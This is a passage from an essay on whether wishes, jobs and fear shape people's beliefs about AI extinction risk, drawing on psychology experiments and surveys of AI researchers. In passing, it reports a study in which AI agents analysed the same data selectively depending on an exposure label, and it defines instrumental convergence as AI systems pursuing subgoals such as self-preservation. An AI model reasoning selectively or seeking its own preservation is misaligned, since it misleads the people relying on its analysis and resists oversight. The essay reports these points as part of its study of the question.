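The last row of the table is weak evidence against hope as an explanation. When people stood to gain money, they became slightly worse at spotting the pattern that paid. They may have been hedging, so that the prize for a correct answer would make up for a missed gain. Still, the experiment didn't show that hope distorts judgment as strongly as dread does.

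### Whether people discount bad news

Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist at University College London, and her colleagues have argued that people also discount bad news about their more distant future. In the usual task, which Garrett and Sharot (2017) describe in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, participants estimate their chance of suffering misfortunes such as robbery, see how common each one is, and then estimate again. In many studies, people changed their estimates more when the news was good.

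In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues objected that the pattern could be a statistical artefact. They simulated perfectly rational agents with no wishes, and these agents also seemed to learn more from good news, as Medical Xpress (2016) reported. The problem arises partly because the task compares a person's own risk with an average. Suppose a woman in a safe neighbourhood puts her own chance of robbery at 10% and the average at 40%. If she learns that the average is 30%, that is good news, because it is lower than she thought. The experimenter records it as bad news because 30% is higher than her own 10%, so when she sensibly doesn't raise her estimate, she looks like an optimist.

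Garrett and Sharot replied that two earlier studies had asked people for both numbers, sorted the answers correctly and still found the bias. They added that most of Shah's simulated agents thought themselves safer than average, which didn't match how real participants answered. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports a similar comparison in which people showed the bias but simulated rational agents did not.

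The critics then tested events that few people would have feelings about, such as whether the next passing car will be black. In *Optimism where there is none* (2022), Jason Burton, Shah and their co-authors report the same lopsided pattern, though it varied between samples and methods of analysis. Burton said that optimism bias may still exist but that current methods "return false positives" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2021). In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023), Garrett and Sharot ran their own version with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent. They found no such pattern and attributed Burton's result to changes to the task.

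The two groups disagree about which version of the task is fair, so repeating the same experiments may not settle the matter. The evidence for optimistic updating about misfortunes is fairly solid, but it is less clear that wishes cause it. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022), which Shah co-wrote, found the pattern in healthy people but not in people with depression.

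It is also unclear whether the pattern applies to a danger that everyone shares. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, found that when people estimated risks to the population, their existing beliefs could explain the lopsided updating. In the first study of *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, 43% of 109 people gave more weight to good news about the climate and 48% to bad news, not a significant difference. Extinction would kill the person making the estimate along with everyone else, so neither kind of study fits it exactly. The claim that sceptics suffer from optimism bias is based mostly on research about burglary and illness.

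### When fear makes people pay attention

Fear can also make people take bad news more seriously. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, told some volunteers that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic in front of judges, and others that they would write a short essay that nobody would judge. Both groups then did Sharot's task, and the bias towards good news vanished in the group expecting to give a speech. Among firefighters on duty, the more anxious ones also took better account of bad news. The laboratory study had only 36 participants, but they were assigned to the two groups at random, so a flaw in the task should have affected both groups about equally.

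These results may be compatible with the shock experiments. People waiting for a shock were judging the risk they feared, and believing they were safe was the only way to feel better. People dreading a speech were judging unrelated risks such as card fraud, so believing their bank cards were safe would not have eased their dread. Fear may therefore lead to denial when a comforting belief would relieve it, and to vigilance when the fear comes from something other than the risk being judged.

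That is a guess, since the experiments differed in many other ways, but it could be tested. If it is right, frightening people with a vivid extinction scenario should make some of them doubt the scenario, especially if they feel helpless. People who are already anxious about a war or their job should be more willing to accept the same warning.

### Avoiding the news altogether

Some people protect their mood by avoiding information that might upset them. Engelmann and colleagues cite research by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey on people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. These people were optimistic about their health but reluctant to take the test that would show whether they were right. Engelmann and colleagues caution that the research can't show whether a wish to avoid anxiety caused the optimism.

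Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, hears something similar about AI. In a published conversation with Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, Meindertsma says many people tell him openly that they would rather not look into the subject because it sounds so bad. That can be a sensible choice, since a person who can do nothing about a danger may lose sleep by learning about it and gain nothing.

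Avoidance explains public indifference better than it explains expert doubt. Someone who avoids a subject will have few arguments and no firm estimate. That doesn't describe LeCun or Marcus, who often argue about AI. Concerned people may also have arguments they would rather avoid. A researcher who gave up another career for AI safety might not want to read a good argument that the danger is small.

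### Doom as a source of meaning

One theory is that people want to believe in doom because of what the belief offers them. A person who thinks the world may end within ten years, and that a few thousand people could prevent it, has a part in the most important events in history. They also have colleagues who share the burden.

Scholars of religion first noticed the pattern among optimists. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci argued that popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others repeat the promises of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, a perfect world will soon replace a flawed one, and people will exchange their mortal bodies for better ones, which in the AI books means copying their minds into machines. Newport's guess that AI companies believe in technological salvation is a recent version of Geraci's argument.

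The sociologist James Hughes extended the comparison to fear in an essay for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He discussed millennialism, the expectation that a perfect world will soon replace the present one, often after a catastrophe. Hughes warned that it encourages magical thinking, sectarianism and too much optimism or pessimism. But he thought it could overcome inertia and push institutions to take needed precautions.

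A prediction's resemblance to religious prophecy is not evidence for or against it. Preachers have interpreted the Book of Revelation as predicting nuclear war, but nuclear weapons are real. An astronomer who discovered an asteroid heading for Earth would soon have a date for the end of the world, a small group of believers and a plan to save people, and the asteroid would still be real. Writers who look for parallels can also miss differences. Religious prophecies usually promise that the righteous will survive, but in the extinction scenario AI kills everyone, including the people who warned about it.

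The theory would be more convincing if people who joined the AI safety field had been lonelier or had less sense of purpose beforehand than people starting similar careers. That would help explain why they joined, though they could still be right about AI.

### The flying saucers that never came

People who compare fear of AI to a doomsday cult often assume that believers cling harder to a prophecy after it fails. That idea owes much to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer.

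No saucer came. According to the book, the believers decided that their goodness had saved the world and began seeking the converts they had shunned. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict and may relieve it by explaining the evidence away.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's followers had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. They had published the prophecy in a magazine, planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to join.

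The researchers also interfered with the group, which revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and went outside, where he asked Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had burned every bridge and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back in and announced that his faith had returned, and Martin wrote the message that called off the flood. The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

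Kelly has strong evidence that the researchers interfered, because much of it comes from their own notes. It is less certain that the belief died out. He found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, and they and Martin went on believing in messages from aliens. The historian Aaron Gulyas, interviewed for The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, said that the Laugheads and Martin had become more committed to UFOs. He also said that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks.

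Kelly counts belief as having survived only if people still believed the failed prophecy, which seems fair. He also cites studies of other groups, including a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm after its prediction failed. Critics of AI safety therefore can't rely on Martin's followers to show that worried people will never change their minds. But most worried people give a probability spread over years instead of a date, so their forecasts will never fail on a single morning, as the prophecy did for Martin's followers.

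### What people say about their own feelings

First-person accounts are testimony. They are good evidence of how people understand their own feelings, and weaker evidence of what formed their opinions.

Meindertsma says he thought about AI safety for years without feeling afraid. After GPT-4 came out, he pictured how things could go wrong in his own life, and then cried every few days for about two months. He compares the experience to grief, and still has to stick his "head in the sand" now and then to function. Because he was interested in the danger long before he feared it, fear can't have caused that interest, though it may have made him more certain.

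Ivanov had panic attacks after reading a conversation with LaMDA, an earlier Google model. He calls himself an anxious person and says this adds to his urge to act. He also finds AI safety work "a lot of fun" because it is competitive and always gives him something to improve. When poor health kept him from working for a couple of months, he noticed he was thinking much less about the risk. This would fit with the work sustaining his worry, but illness can also distract people from distant concerns.

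Meindertsma and Ivanov admit that they see the other camp's coping mechanisms more easily than their own, and expect that two sceptics could find plenty of delusions among people worried about AI. Meindertsma suggests that the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who would welcome AI as humanity's successor, is coping with the threat by deciding to like it. This is a guess about another person's mind, so it deserves less weight than what Meindertsma reports about himself.

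People who still doubt the danger seldom describe their doubt as a comfort, perhaps because seeing it that way would make them question it. Bengio had already changed his mind when he described looking away from the danger. Ivanov's mother told him that she wants to believe he is wrong, but the account is his. LeCun and Huang would probably sound unworried if they had weighed the evidence fairly and found the danger slight, but they might sound the same if they had never been able to face it.

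## Experiments on whether wanting a conclusion changes belief

Yann LeCun, who has a start-up, and Evan Hubinger, who works on a safety team, may each have chosen work that fitted what he already thought, so comparing their opinions can't show how the work affected either of them. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random which answer would suit each person. If people then drift towards the answer that suits them, the role or interest they were given must have caused the drift.

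### Plaintiffs and defendants

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues based the best-known test of this kind on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The experiment randomly assigns two students to be plaintiff and defendant, and both read the same 27 pages about the case. Each then predicts how much a judge awarded the motorcyclist after reading the same pages. An accurate prediction earns a bonus, so neither student gains by bluffing.

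In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that students playing plaintiffs in their earlier experiments predicted, on average, that the judge would award almost twice as much as students playing defendants predicted. The judge had awarded $30,560. The students then had 30 minutes to settle and paid imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took. In one group of 49 pairs, the two predictions differed by about $6,600 on average when the pair settled and by about $41,800 when it didn't.

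*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 version of the experiment in which half the students learned their roles before reading the file. The others read it and made their predictions before learning their roles, and the gap between the two sides' predictions was smaller. Only 6% of these pairs failed to settle, against 28% of those who had known their roles from the start, although both groups had the same money at stake when they negotiated. An interest seems to bias people mainly while they are taking in the evidence, and to have less effect on estimates they have already made. If that holds for AI, a researcher who formed a view of the danger before joining a lab is better protected from this bias than one who first met the arguments as an employee.

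Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Participants who learned their role first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication a success, which seems more favourable than their results justify.

The bias appears to come from what people overlook. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute it to selective evaluation of information. When Babcock and colleagues asked students to list the weaknesses of their own case before predicting, the average gap in predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676. Some students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, but telling people about the bias had not reduced it in earlier work, because they expected it in their opponents and thought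 themselves immune.

People's beliefs can also shift toward the conclusion they want when no money is at stake. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 students at two leading American law schools argue an insider trading case as a classroom exercise. The students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as judge. Afterwards, more than half of the government's advocates predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's advocates. The share among judges was in between. Most students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier. Reminding some of them to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

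Spamann hesitates to call this bias motivated reasoning, citing work by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which it persisted after the role ended and people no longer had any reason to favour a side. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) also describes earlier experiments in which people's assigned roles biased their own verdicts. One explanation is that people fit the evidence into a coherent story while they are arguing, and then keep the story. If so, an AI lab employee who sold all their shares might keep beliefs that were convenient when they owned them.

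### Debaters who came to believe their side

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied debaters at four international competitions, who have more practice and more to lose than students in a classroom. Organisers assign sides at random, and winning brings prestige. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions, on subjects such as regulating large technology companies. After 15 minutes of preparation, just before the first speech, they estimated how likely factual statements were to be true. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize.

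One debate motion was about regretting freedom of movement in the European Union. For this motion, debaters judged how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Across all the motions, debaters thought a statement was about 7 percentage points more likely to be true if it helped their side than if it helped the other. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms, where their skill made no difference. Before the debate, they showed no clear bias in how they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

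An hour of listening to the other side did little to close the gap. Debaters could list more of their opponents' arguments afterward, but the two sides still differed by about 5 points on the facts, and most of that difference lasted until the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts as the others, but were just as biased in their confidence about which side would win.

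Debaters who happened to believe in the side they drew also got higher marks for their speeches. This suggests that self-persuasion can be useful, since people may argue better for what they believe. Two of the routes from an incentive to a public claim, strategic statement and self-persuasion, may also overlap. A lab's lobbyist, or a campaigner against the labs, might begin by saying what the job requires and end up believing it.

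Averaged over the three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the size that Schwardmann and colleagues calculated for seven earlier laboratory studies. The earlier effects may have been larger because laboratory researchers choose topics that provoke bias, and because journals prefer striking results. The effect also varied greatly between motions. For the motion on hiring private military companies against terrorism, the bias in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. Nobody has run the test with a motion about extinction from AI.

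### How unbiased people can read evidence differently

In the experiments above, chance decided what people wanted. Much other research on motivated reasoning compares people who already disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and infers bias when each group trusts the evidence it likes. The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand renew the objection from the 1970s that people who like a conclusion usually believed it beforehand too. The political scientist Andrew Little analyses the same problem formally in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*. (Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)

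Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and a worried colleague thinks there is an 80% chance. A testing group that neither knows reports that the model is dangerous. Before the report, both thought there was a 50% chance that the group was competent. A competent group always gets the right answer, and an incompetent group's answer is as random as a coin flip.

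From the sceptic's point of view, a competent group had only a 20% chance of reporting danger, while an incompetent group had a 50% chance. The sceptic's new probability that the group is competent is therefore:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

For the colleague, replacing 0.2 with 0.8 gives a 0.62 probability that the group is competent. The sceptic now thinks the group is probably incompetent and the colleague thinks it is probably competent, although both wanted only the truth. If a second unknown group then reports that the model is safe, the two reports cancel out. The sceptic returns to 20% and the colleague to 80%, and each thinks more highly of the group that agreed with them. An onlooker could easily mistake this for motivated reasoning on both sides. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper's 1979 study of opinions on the death penalty is open to the objection that its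 results could have arisen in the same way.

AI agents can also analyse evidence selectively. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents identical invented medical data and changed only the label on the exposure. The agents most often concluded that the exposure caused throat cancer when it was labelled alcohol, which they had rated beforehand as a more likely cause, and least often when it was labelled COVID-19 vaccination. Some also analysed the data more selectively when the label made the result look unlikely. Yang treats such selective analysis as a sign of motivated reasoning, but defines motivated reasoning as protecting a prior belief. The agents had no careers or friendships to protect, so selective analysis doesn't prove that the analyst wanted a particular conclusion.

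### Thaler's way of separating wishes from beliefs

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler avoids the problem by asking people for their own best guess and using that guess as the baseline.

Suppose a sceptic is asked what percentage of AI researchers think extinction from AI is a serious possibility. The sceptic answers 20%, meaning they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 20%. A computer then randomly picks one of two sources, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies, without revealing which it picked. The sceptic receives a message from that source saying that the true figure is higher than the sceptic's guess.

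The sceptic thought "higher" and "lower" equally likely, so the honest source and the lying source were equally likely to send this message. An unbiased sceptic should therefore say there is a 50% chance that the source is honest. A worried colleague who guessed 60% and is told that the figure is lower should give the same answer. Their prior beliefs differ enormously, but this does not affect what an unbiased person should say.

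| Message to the sceptic | Unbiased answer: chance the source is honest | Biased answer |
|---|---|---|
| The true figure is higher than your guess | 50% | 45% |
| The true figure is lower than your guess | 50% | 55% |

The 10-point difference in the last column most likely comes from the sceptic's preference for a low figure. It can't come from the sceptic's prior belief about AI researchers.

Thaler tested about 1,000 Americans on subjects such as crime, immigration and racial discrimination. They rated a message as about 9 percentage points more likely to be true when it favoured their own party than when it favoured the other. The method relies on honest guesses. However, a sceptic who says 20% while privately suspecting 25% should find "higher" more believable than "lower", so this kind of misreporting would hide some of the bias rather than create it.

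In a second paper, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler used politically neutral questions where one answer was better news about the world, such as how many people survive cancer and how many infants die. Among more than 1,500 people, he found no tendency to trust the good news more, and could rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for political questions. This counts against the theory that people dismiss the danger from AI merely because a safe world is more pleasant to believe in. Amsterdam students waiting for an electric shock did see what they hoped to, but the shock was seconds away and would hurt them personally. For a distant danger that everyone shares, loyalty to a group may distort judgment more than hope does.

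### Whether skill or money protects people

Many of the people who argue about AI risk are good with numbers. Dan Kahan and his colleagues suspected that this skill could make motivated reasoning worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, they showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial. Among patients who used a skin cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the biggest number.

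Other participants saw the same kind of table with labels about gun control, so that the correct answer pleased either liberals or conservatives. People were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among the least numerate and about 45 among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people who can do the calculation tend to do it only when the quick answer is unwelcome.

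The numeracy finding has not held up well. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. The objection about prior beliefs also applies to Kahan's design, since an unbiased person has good reason to recheck a sum when the answer looks unlikely. The debaters' results suggest that experience can reduce bias on some questions. Both camps claim that clever people on the other side are especially good at fooling themselves about AI, which goes further than this evidence.

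Large rewards for accuracy don't seem to help much. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?*, Benjamin Enke and his colleagues offered university students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that often lead people into errors such as ignoring base rates. The students spent about 40% longer on the problems but did little or no better. No answer was more pleasant than another, so the experiment tested carelessness more than wishful thinking. Still, it shows that wanting to be right is not enough when people don't know where they are going wrong. The debaters' tenfold prize tested motivated beliefs more directly and had no clear effect on them.

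Professional researchers have more training than any of these participants and more freedom to choose their methods. In a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, George Borjas and Nate Breznau studied 71 teams that had received the same data and been asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The 158 researchers had first stated their own views on immigration policy. The teams ran 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams in favour of immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, while teams against it tended to find that it reduced support.

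The researchers' politics were not randomly assigned, so prior beliefs could explain some of this. A researcher who expects one result may honestly suspect a mistake when a model produces the opposite. But other researchers rated the teams' methods without seeing the results, and they gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side. It is hard to see why sensible expectations alone would have made those teams' methods worse. The teams also had a fixed dataset and a narrow question. A forecaster estimating the risk from AI has to choose the question, the evidence and the method, which leaves much more room for preferences to affect the result.

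### How Germans judged AI's performance

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested bias about AI itself, using tables like Kahan's. In their first study, 1,692 Germans saw invented figures on satisfaction among parking permit applicants at two offices. One office had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones (78% satisfied), and the other had 202 and 41 (83%). Some participants saw the offices labelled as two municipalities, while others were told that human clerks had handled one set of applications and AI the other. A second study, with 2,464 people, compared self-driving cars with ordinary ones, and AI with psychiatrists at predicting which prisoners would reoffend.

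With neutral labels, participants' feelings about AI made no difference to their answers about parking permits. With the real labels, people whose feelings fitted the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw the neutral version, and people whose feelings clashed with it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for cars were similar. On questions about prisoners, feelings about AI led people to miss an unwelcome answer but didn't help them find a welcome one. Opinions about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly mattered much less, except on questions about prisoners.

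These are large effects, but only 52% of the answers in the parking study were correct, when guessing would have produced 50%. Many participants evidently couldn't do the sum or didn't try. Someone who has to guess, and who thinks computers are bad at paperwork, will sensibly pick the clerks even with no wish to protect that opinion. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge the related problem that people may treat the table as one more claim to weigh against what they already believe. Their results are a reason for caution about evaluations of AI, since people who like AI and people who dislike it can draw different answers from the same simple figures. But the results don't show that wishes caused the difference, and they concern parking permits, a very different subject from the end of the world.

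### From an afternoon to a career

The experiments that randomly assigned people to roles show that having a stake in a conclusion can change sincere beliefs within an hour. It is much harder to say how much a career might change someone's estimate of AI risk.

The debaters' 7-point gap gives a rough sense of scale. It concerned statements they thought were about as likely to be true as false. A percentage point matters more near zero than near 50%, so comparing odds is fairer. Going from 50% to 57% multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same multiplier would raise a p(doom) of 10% to only about 13%, and it would have to be applied about sixteen times to get from 1% to 50%. So either a career shifts people's beliefs far more than a debate does, or most of the difference between the two camps comes from something else.

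A career might well bias people more than a role assigned in an experiment does, because it lasts for years and comes with colleagues, a salary and a reputation. But bias doesn't necessarily grow over time. The debaters' bias didn't clearly grow during the debate. Spamann's students who had known their role for five days were no more biased than those who had known it for half an hour, though the two groups took the class in different semesters and read different materials.

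Experience could also correct a bias if people found out when they were wrong. Babcock and colleagues doubt that even lawyers often learn this way, because someone who loses in court can blame the judge. A person who forecasts catastrophe from AI within thirty years may never find out whether the forecast was right.

Many people at the labs have a financial stake but, unlike the debaters, don't argue for a side. The economist Guy Mayraz tested that situation by showing people charts of past wheat prices and asking them to predict the next price. He paid "farmers" more if the price was high and "bakers" more if it was low, with a separate bonus for accuracy. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers, although neither group had to persuade anyone. The sums were small and the predictions took minutes, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size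 when someone holds millions of dollars in shares.

Babcock and Loewenstein studied real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. These talks depend partly on which neighbouring districts each side considers comparable, and each side tended to choose districts that favoured its own case. The negotiators had real money at stake, but they were not randomly assigned to their sides, and Autor notes that their statements might have been strategic.

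The plaintiffs and defendants in Babcock's experiment also read the same 27 pages, but lab engineers and campaigners see different evidence. After ten years, the engineers and campaigners could hold very different beliefs about AI even if each had fairly judged everything they saw.

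## Do stated beliefs follow employers, and do they match private ones?

If jobs shape what people believe about AI, researchers with different employers should give different answers to surveys about its risks. Four surveys since mid-2024 allow a rough comparison, though their results at first seem very different from one another.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran one of these surveys in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey of 4,260 people who had written AI papers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with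 training or experience in machine learning. Field must have run the survey after June 2024, because participants read an essay published that month. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed leaders in AI safety and neighbouring fields, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public.

| Survey | When people answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
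| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | 2024 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | More than half said at least 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 4,260 researchers | June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field, 111 experts | Between June 2024 and 2025 | Are catastrophic risks from AI generally overstated? | 43% agreed |
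| Summit organisers, 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median of 25% |

The figure in the first row comes from Alexander, who adds that 72% of those researchers wanted more priority for safety research.

### How the question changes the answer

The UCL survey asked for a person's biggest worry, and someone can think extinction quite possible without naming it. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of AI-assisted fraud at nearly 100% may sensibly write "fraud". The most frequent answer, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of replies. O'Donovan and colleagues also put replies about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) into separate categories, although some of those people may have had a similar catastrophe in mind. The team presents its 3% as a corrective to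 the safety field's interest in speculative risks. The figure is good evidence that most researchers were more worried about other things in 2024, but we can infer little from it about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

Grace's question has a different weakness, because it gives people a scenario they might never have raised themselves. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. The median was 5% on most versions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence for her conclusion that alarmed researchers didn't produce the result by responding at a higher rate. But if people who have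 barely considered a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may mean little more than "unlikely, but possible".

Field's results show how much wording matters even within one sample. While 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position, but quoting only one figure would mislead readers about what these people think.

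The summit's question didn't mention AI, so the median of 25% also covers nuclear war and anything else that could end or permanently disempower humanity. One participant put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and thought disempowerment made up most of the danger.

Grace's group and the UCL team distrust each other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk runs Grace's survey, and that its framing undermines the findings. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Grace replies that there is little reason to please any particular funder because this kind of work is easy to fund. The UCL team had commitments too, since its paper criticises the safety field for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones. Each team asked a question that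 suited its own idea of what matters. Even if both analysed the answers fairly, they could have given the public very different impressions of AI researchers.

Opinion has probably moved since 2024. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

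### Who chooses to answer

In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a paid survey, and 15% did. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so worried people had no special reason to reply. The UCL team offered no payment. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but its analysis covers only 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, or 4.3%.

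Self-selection can have a large effect on survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard. They were asked almost the same question as Grace's, and their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. The wording differed slightly, and AI had improved a good deal in the two years between the surveys, but much of the difference probably comes from who decided to attend.

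The Harvard audience, few of whom presumably earned a living from AI safety, also gave higher estimates than the safety leaders at the summit. People can evidently arrive at a very high estimate without a salary from the field. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as the median researcher's in 2023. Critics complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and one organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

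### Differences between universities and companies

If working for an AI company made people exaggerate the danger, industry staff should sound more alarmed than academics, and if it made them play the danger down, they should sound calmer. On Grace's extinction question in 2023, the median answer was at least 5% in both groups, so neither effect was obvious.

In the UCL survey, company staff were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI, and almost none of them named environmental damage as their main concern, compared with 2% at universities and research organisations. Both results fit their employers' interests. But company staff were also more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%), which are awkward subjects for a firm that sells AI.

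The most useful comparison may be on copyright, because free training data is worth a great deal to AI companies. Among academics, 47% said that companies should train models only on work whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 43% of industry researchers. The difference was not significant. If employers' interests strongly shaped researchers' opinions, one would expect a larger gap here. However, many of the industry researchers probably work for firms that don't train large models and so have no stake in the answer.

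Field compared safety researchers with the other two groups, scoring agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
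| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Only seven safety researchers and fourteen industry staff seem to have answered, since every average that Field reports is a whole number of sevenths for the first group and of fourteenths for the second. With so few people, the differences between academics and industry could easily be chance. Still, it is mildly surprising that industry staff were the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time.

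The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on the first statement is too big to attribute to chance. But most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so they may not represent safety researchers in general.

These surveys therefore show a wide gap between people who work on AI safety and other researchers, but little gap between universities and companies. They don't separate frontier labs from other firms. In the later interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, lab researchers were more likely than academics to expect an intelligence explosion. A survey that grouped lab researchers with engineers at banks and chipmakers could miss such a difference.

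### What a gap between groups can't show

Suppose safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 25% on average and other researchers put it at 5%. Either selection or self-persuasion could produce that gap.

| | Safety researchers before they joined | Safety researchers now | Other researchers then | Other researchers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure selection | 25% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Pure self-persuasion | 5% | 25% | 5% | 5% |

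A survey taken once measures only the "now" columns, which are identical in both rows. A larger sample or a better question wouldn't help.

The same problem affects Field's finding that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that people working on AI safety should explain its concepts better. That makes sense if understanding the arguments makes people worry, but the finding could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read them.

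Researchers would have to question the same people before and after they change jobs to separate the two explanations. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a panel of scientists, industry leaders and forecasters whose views the institute tracks every month. If the institute also recorded where panellists work, it could see whether their estimates change after they move to a new employer. AI Impacts has run its survey four times, and some people have probably answered more than once and changed employers in between.

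Such a study would need a comparison group, because nearly everyone may have become more worried as AI improved. Applicants to a competitive training programme such as MATS would be good subjects, because those who only just got in and those who only just missed out should have started with similar views. If those who got in were much more worried two years later than those who missed out, the programme or the career that followed it probably caused the difference.

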